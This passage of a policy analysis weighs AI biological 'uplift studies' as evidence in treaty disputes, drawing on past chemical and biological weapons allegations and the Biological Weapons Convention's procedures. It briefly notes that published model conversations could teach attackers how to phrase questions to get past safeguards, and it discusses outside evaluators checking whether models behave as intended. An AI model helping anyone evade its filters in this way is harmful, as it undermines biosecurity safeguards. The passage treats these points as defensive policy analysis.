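A second US accusation from the same years turned out much worse for the United States. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. In 1981 the US government announced that leaves from the region contained mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. It accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam for use against resistance fighters, and of using toxins itself in Afghanistan.

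Finding a toxin on a leaf is evidence of an attack only if the toxin would rarely be there otherwise. American officials argued that these toxins did not occur naturally in the region in such amounts, but they had few samples from places where nobody had reported an attack. Moulds that produce such toxins also grow naturally on plants. Without better data on leaves that had not been exposed to an attack, no one could estimate the likelihood ratio, or even be confident that it was much above 1. British and American military laboratories later tested many more samples and could not confirm the original results.

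The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. Meselson and other scientists proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes fly out in large numbers and defecate together. This would explain the pollen, which would not be expected from a chemical attack. Some officials answered that the attackers might have deliberately added pollen to the poison. That was possible, but nobody had suggested it before the pollen was found, and changing an accusation to fit each new fact makes it harder to test.

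The remaining evidence was the refugees' testimony. Many refugees had certainly suffered, and some may have become ill after real attacks with conventional weapons or other chemicals. But interviewers had often sought out people who said they had seen chemical attacks, which is a poor way to learn how common such attacks were. UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and in 1982 they reached no firm conclusion. Wampler and Blanton write that the accusations were eventually found to be unsubstantiated. A few researchers still believe some of the attacks took place.

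The failure also made the Sverdlovsk accusation harder to believe. Wampler and Blanton suggest that it probably increased Meselson's doubts about the anthrax claims, because those claims came from the same intelligence agencies. If a state makes a grave charge on weak statistical evidence, others may discount its next charge, even if it is true.

### Why an uplift estimate is a different kind of evidence

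The events at Ltamenah and Sverdlovsk happened at known places and times and left traces, so investigators could ask how probable those traces were under each explanation. Even the yellow rain case, where it was unclear whether there had been any attacks, involved particular leaves and spots. State A's uplift study has no such traces, because it only predicts how well people like its participants would do if they tried a task.

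Investigators use a kind of forecast when they run simulations, such as those of the falling cylinders in Douma. They could compare the simulated damage with the actual damage and reject the scenarios that did not fit. Scientists can similarly test a method for matching chemical samples on pairs whose origin they already know. But nobody has a set of states, some known to have secret weapons programmes and some known not to, on which to test whether a high uplift figure distinguishes the two groups.

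An uplift estimate could still affect an investigation after an attack, and it might well help the accused. Investigators often suspect a state because a weapon seems too difficult for anyone else to make. Suppose that, for this reason alone, they think State B's military is 99 times as likely as a private group to have carried out a nerve agent attack. B could reply that AI models have made private groups more capable. If a good study showed that a model tripled such groups' chance of making the agent, and the groups had access to the model, B's military would be 33 times as likely to be responsible instead of 99. The probability that B was responsible would fall from 99 percent to 97 percent.

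That change is small, and evidence from the impurities in the nerve agent could easily outweigh it in either direction. It would matter more if the initial odds had been closer to even, or if AI had also led many more groups to try. But B would need a study of people attempting chemical work, since A's study of novices doing biology would be of little use to it.

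## Whether other states can check an uplift study

State B has little reason to believe a study just because State A cites it, and governments outside the dispute will want to test it themselves. The Active Site trial is unusually open, but even there a suspicious government could not check everything.

### Funding and registration

Two of the trial's three main funders could be suspected of opposite biases. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the tested models, so a sceptic might think it wanted a low figure. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, might have preferred a high one. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio did each have a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies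 helped design and run the trial. Nothing suggests that any of them distorted the result, but if B's company competes with those six, B could reasonably object to their involvement.

Researchers register a study by filing a dated plan before anyone knows the results. The Active Site team registered its protocol before participants started work, and its detailed statistical plan during the trial, before the analysts knew who was in which group. The later plan replaced the main statistical test because the original one is unreliable when there are few successes. Both documents are public, so B's statisticians could see what changed and when, and confirm that the pooled estimate was not part of the original plan.

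An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups using a public program. The program draws its random numbers from a public service run by the US standards agency, at times the team had registered in advance. An auditor with the list of participants could therefore rerun the program and confirm that nobody had put the best students in the AI group.

### Testing the same model again

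To repeat the trial exactly, another laboratory would need the same models. The AI group started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, then got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. These models run on their developers' servers, and developers withdraw old models as they release new ones. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has released publicly. This preserves the evidence but does not oblige Anthropic to let a foreign laboratory use it. The problem is much smaller if a company lets people download the weights, because anyone can then keep a copy and test it years later.

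Safeguards also make an uplift study harder to check. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, and an outside laboratory normally needs the developer's help to get such a version. If a laboratory in State C tested the public version and found less uplift, it could not tell whether the first study was wrong or the classifiers had reduced the uplift.

In the dispute between A and B, this gives B an advantage. B's regulators can ask the company for the old model and for unfiltered access, while A has to hope that the company agrees. B could even order a repeat of the study, though A would probably distrust the result. If B blocked any outside test, A could say so publicly, but B might only be protecting its company's trade secrets.

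### What researchers, companies and governments publish

Active Site published its analysis code and its success thresholds, including the number of living cells in each sample. The trial's data statement lists the registered plans but not the participants' conversations with the models, which the team also collected. Other researchers would need those conversations to check, for example, how often the models recommended the wrong DNA sequences.

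AI companies usually publish less about their own studies. A system card typically gives average scores and sometimes the size of each group, but not the full tasks, marking scheme or answers. A reader of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, cannot judge whether the scientists' plans deserved the marks they got.

Government institutes can also be hard to check. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on trends across more than 30 models without naming them. The report may be useful to a reader who wants to know where AI is heading, but State A could not use its figures against one company's model.

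Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. The results of an uplift trial are easier to check, because the claim that a certain share of a group grew cells to a stated threshold is specific enough for someone with the records to disprove if it is wrong.

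### The terms for outside evaluators

In late 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators see more of their unpublished information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it does not publish some information about its safety work because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

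These terms are better than the previous ones, but they have not always let the public see more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

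Anthropic said those redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. In an uplift study, a company might also redact details that could help someone make a weapon. A foreign government would need to know which reason applied to each redaction, because it has much less cause to accept the commercial one.

The same assessment shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a company reported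 an uplift estimate this way, foreign governments that saw only the public version would get a more confident answer than the company's own staff had.

Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and METR has too few staff. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. B could add that METR is American and that one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers works there.

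OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions for Apollo's team, which will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

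For a treaty dispute, the larger problem is that the evaluators with the strongest publication rights so far have been studying something other than biological risk. The four at OpenAI are examining whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they did not. METR's November assessment concerned the speed of AI research. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has had outside experts assess how well GPT-5 could help to plan laboratory work.

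### Disclosure that does not help an attacker

Publishing everything about an uplift study could be dangerous. If scientists graded plans for producing a real biological weapon, the best plan and their corrections would amount to instructions for making it. Attackers could also learn from conversations with the model how to phrase questions so that it answers, and they would learn from a list of common failures where they need help.

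Active Site avoided most of this by choosing harmless tasks. Participants worked with a common human cell line, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate. These choices let the team safely publish so much, but they also make the trial less relevant to weapons. A study of something closer to a weapon would be more relevant to A's case, but its researchers would have to withhold more.

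One compromise is to let a few experts with security clearance read what the public cannot. A, B and some neutral states could each name a biologist and a statistician. The group would read the tasks and conversations in a secure room, then publish answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the markers followed the marking scheme and whether the data produce the reported figures. Such reviewers can be independent, as Meselson was when he doubted the CIA's evidence on Sverdlovsk. But a panel could reach the wrong conclusion, as he did, if it saw only part of the evidence, such as what a company chose to show it.

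An expert could also take the dangerous details home to a government with a secret weapons programme. The panel should therefore be small and see no more than it needs. The OPCW let all 193 member states read its classified analysis of the Ltamenah sarin, but instructions for making a weapon should not be shared that widely.

Researchers could help the panel by publishing a hash of the secret task file when they register a study. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file would produce a different code. Reviewers could later use the hash to confirm that they were reading the original tasks, and it would reveal nothing to an attacker.

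### Repeating the study in other countries

Review can show that researchers did what they reported, but not that other people would get the same result. The Active Site trial was run at a single site. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

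Skilled staff are harder to find than money for repeating the Active Site trial, which took four people more than a year. In a commentary published by METR, one of the trial's researchers puts its cost at $1.9 million, about as much as some written biology tests cost to develop. The commentary suggests running such trials every six months, paid for jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so a laboratory that waited for the published result before starting its own might be testing a model that few people still used. It would be better for laboratories in several regions to start their trials at the same time.

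The OPCW has a similar system for chemical samples. Inspectors seal each sample and record everyone who handles it, and the inspected state may keep a portion. If the samples leave the site for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must test them, and laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay designated. Governments could copy much of this for uplift studies by approving laboratories in advance, requiring two of them to run each study, and storing a copy of the model in place of the retained sample.

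A second laboratory cannot repeat an uplift study on the same people, as it could repeat a chemical analysis on half of the same sample, because participants who have spent eight weeks learning laboratory work are no longer novices. It has to recruit different people, so its result may differ even if both laboratories did everything correctly. This problem is worse when few participants succeed. If four laboratories each ran the Active Site trial and got exactly its completion rates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the combined risk ratio would still run from about 0.4 to 1.5. That would make a doubling of the completion rate unlikely, but it would not show whether AI helps or hinders.

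### Trust and selective quotation

Even so, a registered trial is easier to check than most intelligence. Most governments could not examine the secret intelligence behind the American accusation over Sverdlovsk, but anyone can read Active Site's protocol and look for mistakes.

But openness mainly helps states that have the laboratories and statisticians to use it. The studies also come from very few places. The largest laboratory trial was American and tested American companies' models. The smaller laboratory study came from Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. A rival of the United States would hardly consider Los Alamos neutral, however careful its researchers were.

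A real result can also support a false accusation. State A could truthfully say that people with AI got further at 21 of 22 laboratory steps, but leave out that they completed the core workflow no more often than people without it. It could cite a test of an unfiltered model as if it described the public product. If B's government had tested the model on dangerous tasks to protect the public, A could present the test as weapons research, much as Russia did in 2022 with real laboratory work in Ukraine. Redactions would make false accusations easier, because A could claim that the missing pages contained the proof and B could not publish them in reply.

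If an accuser quotes an uplift study selectively, the accused state's best response is to point to the full result, which it can do immediately if the study is public. But an accuser can't quote a study that a company never published. If governments started using uplift studies against the countries whose companies published them, companies would have a reason to stop publishing, and everyone would know less about the risk.

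### What a foreign ministry should require

Before relying on an uplift study, even just as evidence that a model increased a risk, a foreign ministry should be able to confirm that:

- neither government in the dispute, nor the model's developer, controlled the design, the analysis or the decision to publish;
- the researchers registered the tasks, thresholds and main analysis before the study began, and dated every later change;
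- someone has stored the exact model and its settings, and approved laboratories can use them;
- the researchers tested the model both with its public safeguards and without them;
- the code and all harmless data are public, and cleared experts from outside the dispute have checked the rest;
- the evaluators may say what a company redacted, why, and whether their conclusions depend on it;
- a laboratory in a country allied to neither side has repeated the study, and its result is public whether or not it agrees with the first;
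- the accusation gives the success rates with and without AI and the range of uncertainty, as well as the risk ratio.

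## Consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention

If State A decides to act on its study, its mildest option in the BWC is a consultation under Article V. The article commits states to consult one another and to cooperate in solving "any problems which may arise" over the treaty's aims or how states apply it. A problem does not have to be a breach, so State A could begin by asking State B a question.

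### How a consultation works

Zanders traces the wording of Article V to a 1971 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. That treaty lets a member verify another's compliance by its own means or with help from others. The BWC's negotiators copied some of the treaty's phrasing but left out verification. Article V therefore obliges B to talk to A but not to let anyone into a laboratory.

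Review conferences worked out the procedure between 1980 and 1991. A state normally begins in private, with a conversation between diplomats or a written note. Governments do not have to tell other members about these exchanges, so outsiders cannot know how many disputes the exchanges have settled, and Article V may work better than its public record suggests.

A state that is still dissatisfied can request a formal consultative meeting, which is open to all members. It sends the request to one or more of the treaty's depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. Members have agreed that any allegation should get a specific and timely response, but there is no penalty for an evasive answer.

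The formal meeting follows the rules of a review conference. In practice, participating states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a conclusion, including the accuser and the accused. The 1991 review conference pointed to a rule for cases where consensus fails, but states did not use it to settle the accusation at either of the two meetings held so far.

In 1972, before the treaty was in force, the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat wrote that consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations", since friends would talk anyway, and "inoperative" when the accuser and the accused are at war or will not cooperate. His argument leaves out the many governments that are neither friends nor enemies. A duty to consult gives their diplomats a reason to ask awkward questions and the other side a reason to answer. But both formal meetings were between hostile states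 and went much as Goldblat predicted.

### Cuba's complaint in 1997

In December 1996 Cuban authorities discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. They suspected an American aircraft, normally used to fumigate drug crops, that had flown over Cuba with permission on 21 October and released a cloud of smoke. Cuba asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December. The United States replied in February that the pilot had used smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner.

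Cuba did not accept this. Over the next few months it took the matter to the UN's food agency, the Secretary-General and the UN Disarmament Commission, while the US State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June 1997 Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to call the treaty's first formal consultative meeting.

The meeting lasted from 25 to 27 August, with a British chair. On the first day, Cuba and the United States each had limited time to argue its case and answer the other's. Several delegations said it would be hard to reach a conclusion immediately, so all members got another month to send written observations, including from their own technical experts. Twelve states did so, and in December the chair passed on their observations with replies from the two governments. He reported that no definitive conclusion was possible, partly because the subject was technically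 complex and too much time had passed.

Cuba's main evidence was that a plane flew over and released something, and a pest appeared some weeks later. Cuba would have seen the same sequence if the insects had arrived on imported plants or on the wind. Evidence about the insects themselves could have distinguished between these explanations, and Zanders points out that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to determine where they came from. Cuba asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed it because it thought its own explanations were sufficient. Cuba could then have turned to the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological and chemical weapons, but it dropped the matter.

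Zanders believes that more technical input would not have changed the outcome, because both Cuba and the United States had to agree to any conclusion. That is true of the formal outcome, but a DNA result would have given the other members a much better idea of whom to believe, and they might have acted on it in their own dealings with the two governments.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia held press conferences and took its allegations to the UN Security Council three times before it questioned the United States under Article V. On 13 June it sent Washington a list of questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on time, saying that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promising an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this response five days later, and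 the next day it requested a formal meeting.

Members agreed on most of the arrangements at a preparatory session in July. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), they adopted the rules of the 2016 review conference and met in private, without a broadcast or summary records. However, states could publish their own papers, which the UN posted online during the meeting, so outsiders could read at least some of the evidence. This was an improvement on 1997, when members released only the final report.

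The meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September under a Hungarian chair. Of the treaty's 184 members at the time, 89 attended. Russia presented its questions on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States answered over two days. On 7 September, 42 states made statements. The only outcome the members could adopt by consensus was a report recording that they had not reached agreement.

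Zanders thinks Russia failed to persuade the overwhelming majority of those present. He has advised the EU's delegation at BWC meetings, and the EU funded his paper, so he is not neutral. But Russia's conduct supports his view that it was not looking for answers. Its delegation kept raising new issues without notifying the other delegations first, and on the first day of the resumed meeting it was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the result. Belarus presented that statement on the last day with seven co-sponsors, including Russia, China and Cuba.

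Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, which did not adopt its proposal for an investigation. In August 2023 Russia told BWC members that its questions still needed answers because the 2022 meeting had ended without consensus, and that a state may start Article V proceedings as often as it likes. Because a finding requires consensus, an accused state can block a false one, but it cannot clear its name if its accuser objects.

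### How Russia argued from capability to purpose

Russia's dossier, which eventually exceeded 300 pages, covered the types and quantities of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories, the research projects that the US Department of Defense had funded there, and documents that Russia said it had captured. Types and quantities are relevant under the treaty's general purpose criterion, but Russia had to show that they had no peaceful justification. Most of its evidence showed only that the laboratories worked with dangerous pathogens and that a foreign military paid for some of the work.

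The laboratories' military funding has an innocent explanation. In 1991 the United States began a programme, later run by the Department of Defense, to stop Soviet weapons, materials and expertise from reaching other countries. In 2005 the department signed an agreement with Ukraine's Ministry of Health to prevent the spread of pathogens and skills that could be used for biological weapons. The funding would therefore look much the same whether or not the laboratories were harmless, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

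Russia also claimed that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed pathogens at the start of the invasion to hide a weapons programme. According to Zanders, the scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), which wanted to prevent an accidental release if the fighting reached the laboratories. Suppose 95 percent of laboratories with a secret programme would destroy their samples as an army approached, and 80 percent of innocent ones would do so on the WHO's advice. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the destruction would be very weak evidence of a programme.

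Ukraine and the United States could also cite a long public record. Many of the captured documents that Russia called classified had been on the websites of the US embassy in Kyiv and a science centre in Ukraine for years. The United States had described its foreign laboratory projects in reports to BWC members, as examples of the peaceful cooperation that Article X encourages. Ukraine had submitted papers in 2004 about its disease monitoring, and scientists on the projects had published their results.

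This openness is evidence of a peaceful purpose, since a state would be less likely to advertise a weapons programme. It is not proof, because a state could publish its civilian research and hide the rest. The Soviet Union ran much of its weapons programme through an ostensibly civilian organisation. To make a strong case, Russia would have needed evidence of something rarely found in public health laboratories, such as far larger quantities of a pathogen than diagnosis or vaccine research requires, or experiments in spreading it as a weapon. Even then, other states would have had to trust that nobody had tampered with material from buildings under Russian control.

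### What State A could do with its study

State A would have no difficulty submitting its study. Article V covers any problem, and the meeting in 2022 had no test that kept out weak or illegible documents. A's best approach would be to ask about the measures B takes to prevent weapons under Article IV, where the study is relevant:

- Did anyone test the model for biological risks before the company released it?
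- Did the study test the version that the public uses, and if not, how much do the safeguards change the result?
- Has B's government examined the study, and what did it do afterwards?
- What result would lead B to require stronger safeguards?

B could answer these questions without admitting a breach. The study would make it harder for B to dismiss them as baseless, because A could cite a specific result and ask for B's view of it. A does not need to prove that the model is dangerous before asking whether anyone has assessed the risk.

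If A instead presented the study as evidence against B's military laboratory, it would be making the same kind of argument as Russia did, with less evidence, since Russia at least had documents about particular laboratories in Ukraine. A's study is irrelevant to this charge, and using it might lead other governments to take A's reasonable questions about safeguards less seriously.

On either charge, the study could not determine a formal outcome. An Article V meeting has no experts of its own to examine the data and no judges to weigh them, and B could block any conclusion it disliked. Even if several other laboratories had repeated the result, B could still refuse to agree that its safeguards were inadequate.

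A could ask the meeting to invite written observations from national experts, as in 1997. A month would be long enough for statisticians to read a public protocol and find errors in the analysis, though not to repeat an eight-week trial. Their comments would probably be most useful to governments that have no experts on AI and biology. But the chair in 1997 collected the observations without deciding which were right, so if the experts disagreed about A's study, the members would have to judge it themselves.

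The procedure is also slow compared with AI development. It took about ten weeks in 2022, from Russia's request to the final report, and five and a half months in 1997, from Cuba's request to the chair's letter. By the time a meeting ended, B's company might have replaced the model in A's study, and B could say that the problem no longer existed. A should therefore ask about B's system for checking new models as well as about the model that A's researchers tested.

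B's answers would be the most useful result for A. If B described its tests and safeguards in detail, A might be reassured, or might find a specific weakness to ask about next. An evasive answer would be weaker evidence, because a government with good oversight of AI might also be evasive, either to protect a company's secrets or to avoid helping people get around its filters. Suppose 60 percent of governments with poor oversight would be evasive, and 30 percent of those with good oversight. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who thought it 50 percent likely that B's oversight was poor should raise that to 67 percent. That would justify further questions but would not prove a breach.

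A private request would probably get better answers than a formal meeting. B could show A's experts a confidential test result without showing it to more than 180 other governments, and could strengthen a safeguard without appearing to admit a violation. A would lose the chance to persuade other states, but it could still request a formal meeting later. If A went to the press first, as Russia did, B would have more reason to treat the questions as propaganda.

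### Annual declarations

Article V is also the basis for annual declarations, which BWC members call confidence-building measures. The forms cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks and national legislation. No state is legally required to submit one, though many regard doing so as a political obligation. In 2022, 99 of the 184 members submitted one.

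B could use its declaration to describe its rules for AI models and list the uplift studies it had commissioned or reviewed. B would be more comfortable presenting an uplift estimate this way than in response to an accusation, because it would choose what to report and could explain the study's limits. If A later claimed that B had ignored the risk, B could use the dated declaration to show what it had told other members and when. If B had reported regular tests for several years and then stopped, other governments would have good reason to ask why.

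The declarations have serious limits as evidence. States write their own, and no international body analyses them or checks whether they are true. They are also confidential unless the submitting state allows publication, so outside scientists often cannot check them for mistakes. When UN disarmament officials told the Security Council in 2022 that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, Russia dismissed the statement because the officials had no means of verifying Ukraine's declarations. Russia was right about this, but it was not evidence of a weapons programme.

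B might not declare a defensive military study of how well a model helps with dangerous tasks, because an accuser can misuse the disclosure. But an undeclared study would look much worse than a declared one if another government discovered it.

### The talks on compliance and verification

A Working Group of BWC members, which decides by consensus, has been discussing how to repair some of these weaknesses since 2023. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second group to develop measures on compliance and verification. That group would consider inspections, mandatory declarations, a possible new organisation, and ways to investigate alleged breaches "rapidly and credibly". The proposal would open negotiations about investigators but would not appoint any.

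Delegations had reached a clear consensus on creating the second group by February 2026, according to Richard Guthrie's report *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). They still disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures and what verification should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have, while many others wanted a wider scope. The American proposal would be bad for A because its best argument concerns Article IV.

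In August the Netherlands presented a compromise that members accepted. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the Dutch delegate said the new text follows the structure of Article I. It covers prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. Inspectors working from that list would look for signs of a weapons programme, which might help to test A's charge against B's military laboratory but would help much less in deciding whether a chatbot needed a better filter.

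CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that members had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of that session. The talks may be further from success than this figure suggests, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes and all the agreed text is provisional until members accept the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on exports of biological materials and technology as especially contentious. A dispute over these controls could therefore block the proposals on verification.

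The final scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. He also noted that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If members adopt the report, it will go to a review conference in 2027. Under the 2025 draft, the second group would then report to the following review conference, due in 2032. The chair has suggested looking for ways to carry out some decisions sooner.

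The draft's other relevant proposal is a scientific advisory mechanism, which comes closer to what A needs. Every member could nominate one expert to a large review group, and a committee of up to 25 scientists would write reports. Smaller temporary groups could study particular subjects with help from outside specialists. Among other tasks, the mechanism would advise on scientific developments that pose a significant risk of misuse, which could easily include AI models.

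Such a group could examine uplift studies together and estimate how much current models help novices. It could also recommend how to choose a baseline, when to test a model without its safeguards, and which results a government should take seriously. A could then cite advice from scientists in many countries, which B would find harder to dismiss than a study A had picked for itself. Members could include minority views in their reports, so experts could dissent without preventing the others from publishing.

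However, the mechanism would be advisory, with no authority over policy, and would not judge State B. States would also control much of its agenda. Under the 2025 draft, a temporary group could begin work only after a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if no state objects before a deadline. If A proposed a group to study models like the one B's company had released, B could block it by objecting in writing.

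## Complaints and threat findings in the UN Security Council

An accused state can block any conclusion in a consultation, so State A may prefer to go to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation or impose sanctions. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, except on questions of procedure.

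State A could lodge a complaint with the Council under Article VI of the BWC, which means accusing State B of breaking the treaty. It could instead rely on the UN Charter and argue that the AI model endangers international peace, whether or not B has broken any treaty. An uplift study suits the second argument better, because the Charter lets the Council act on a future danger.

### What Article VI asks of an accuser

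Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a state may complain to the Security Council if it "finds that any other State Party is acting in breach" of its obligations. The complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Council "may initiate" an investigation, and if it does, every BWC member must cooperate. Zanders points out that this is uneven, because the accuser is expected to be certain but the Council has no obligation to act. States have never agreed how such an investigation would work.

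A bare probability fits the wording badly, because "finds" is stronger than "suspects" and "is acting" is stronger than "may be acting". The diplomat who began with a 5 percent probability that B had a weapons programme had no reason to raise it above 5.9 percent after reading A's study, a probability too low to count as finding a breach. Even at 40 percent, B would more likely be innocent than guilty. The present tense could also help B, because if the company had withdrawn the model before A complained, B could say that any breach was over.

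But a very strict reading would make the article almost pointless, because a state that could already prove a breach would have little need for an investigation. A more sensible reading would require the accuser to reach an honest conclusion, based on evidence it can show, which the investigation would then test. State A could honestly conclude that State B is failing to "prohibit and prevent" weapons under Article IV and cite its study as part of the evidence, but the study gives it no reason to conclude that B's military laboratory is making weapons.

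The BWC's negotiators considered a companion resolution that would have committed the Council to act on complaints and excluded the veto, but they dropped it. A complaint also takes the dispute away from the other BWC members, and the treaty has no procedure for returning it to them if the Council fails to resolve it. Under the CWC, by contrast, OPCW members can consider a grave case before referring it to the Council.

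### Russia's complaint in 2022

On 24 October 2022, Russia lodged the only Article VI complaint so far, about six weeks after the consultative meeting on the same allegations ended without agreement. It accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty through military biological work in Ukraine, and attached a 310-page dossier. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that the dossier contained the same information Russia had given to the meeting.

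Russia had focused there on an American patent that it said could be useful in biological warfare, collections of microbes that it considered irrelevant to Ukraine's common diseases, a Turkish drone with equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the US military's funding of laboratories. The patent and the drone are evidence of capability at most. A patent does not show that anyone has built the device, and equipment that could spray a germ could also spray pesticide. The microbe collections are more relevant, because a laboratory should be able to explain what it keeps. But a public health laboratory has good reason to keep samples of rare diseases, so that it can recognise an outbreak.

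Russia also proposed a resolution to set up a commission of all 15 Council members, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had 28 days to report, but the draft did not specify who would chair it or how it would gather evidence. A visit to the laboratories would have needed Ukraine's permission.

UN disarmament officials had told the Council in March and May that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 27 October they repeated this and added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Zanders thinks their statements still strongly influenced Council members. This influence was partly reasonable, since Russia had no independent support for its accusation.

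When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China supported the commission, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it. The ten elected members all abstained, as they had agreed beforehand, which left the draft seven votes short.

Their explanations give some idea of how much evidence an accuser needs. United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) reports that Norway saw no "probable cause" for further investigation. American courts use that term for the grounds police need to search a house. Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence that would support the charge if nobody rebutted it. Mexico's representative said that an accuser must provide evidence before the Council takes the next step, and that Russia had not done so. China was the least demanding, and considered an investigation reasonable because some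 of Russia's questions remained unanswered.

None of these governments asked for proof of a breach, which is sensible because a needless investigation does much less harm than a wrongful condemnation. If missing a weapons programme is nine times as bad as investigating an innocent state, the Council should investigate whenever the probability of a programme exceeds 10 percent. After A's study, the diplomat's estimate is 5.9 percent, which is below that threshold. The procurement record from the earlier example raises the probability to 51 percent, well above it.

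Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought Russia's allegations lacked evidence. That count may be too high, because India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates spoke mainly about procedure and protecting the treaty. Norway both rejected the evidence and worried about the precedent. Its representative said it had abstained to protect "future good faith requests" under Article VI (Heimerback 2022, in *SC*). That caution might help A, but only if A's request looked more serious than Russia's.

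### Whether the veto applied

With only two votes in favour, the draft would have failed under any rule. But members still disagree about whether the vote was procedural, and the answer could determine whether a later complaint is investigated. If setting up a commission is procedural, nine members can start an investigation even when a permanent member objects. If it is substantive, any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or its allies.

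Zanders argues that the vote was procedural because Russia asked the Council to create a commission, not to decide whether the complaint was justified. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes", without mentioning a permanent member's negative vote. Diplomats from several elected members agreed with Zanders, but at least one permanent member's lawyers thought it was substantive.

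The president's words are weak evidence, because presidents normally use them whenever a draft gets fewer than nine votes. The UN's own descriptions are no clearer. The caption to a United Nations photograph of the vote, *Security Council Meets on Threats to International Peace and Security*, describes the three Western members as having "vetoed" the draft. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, also assumed before the vote that a veto was possible.

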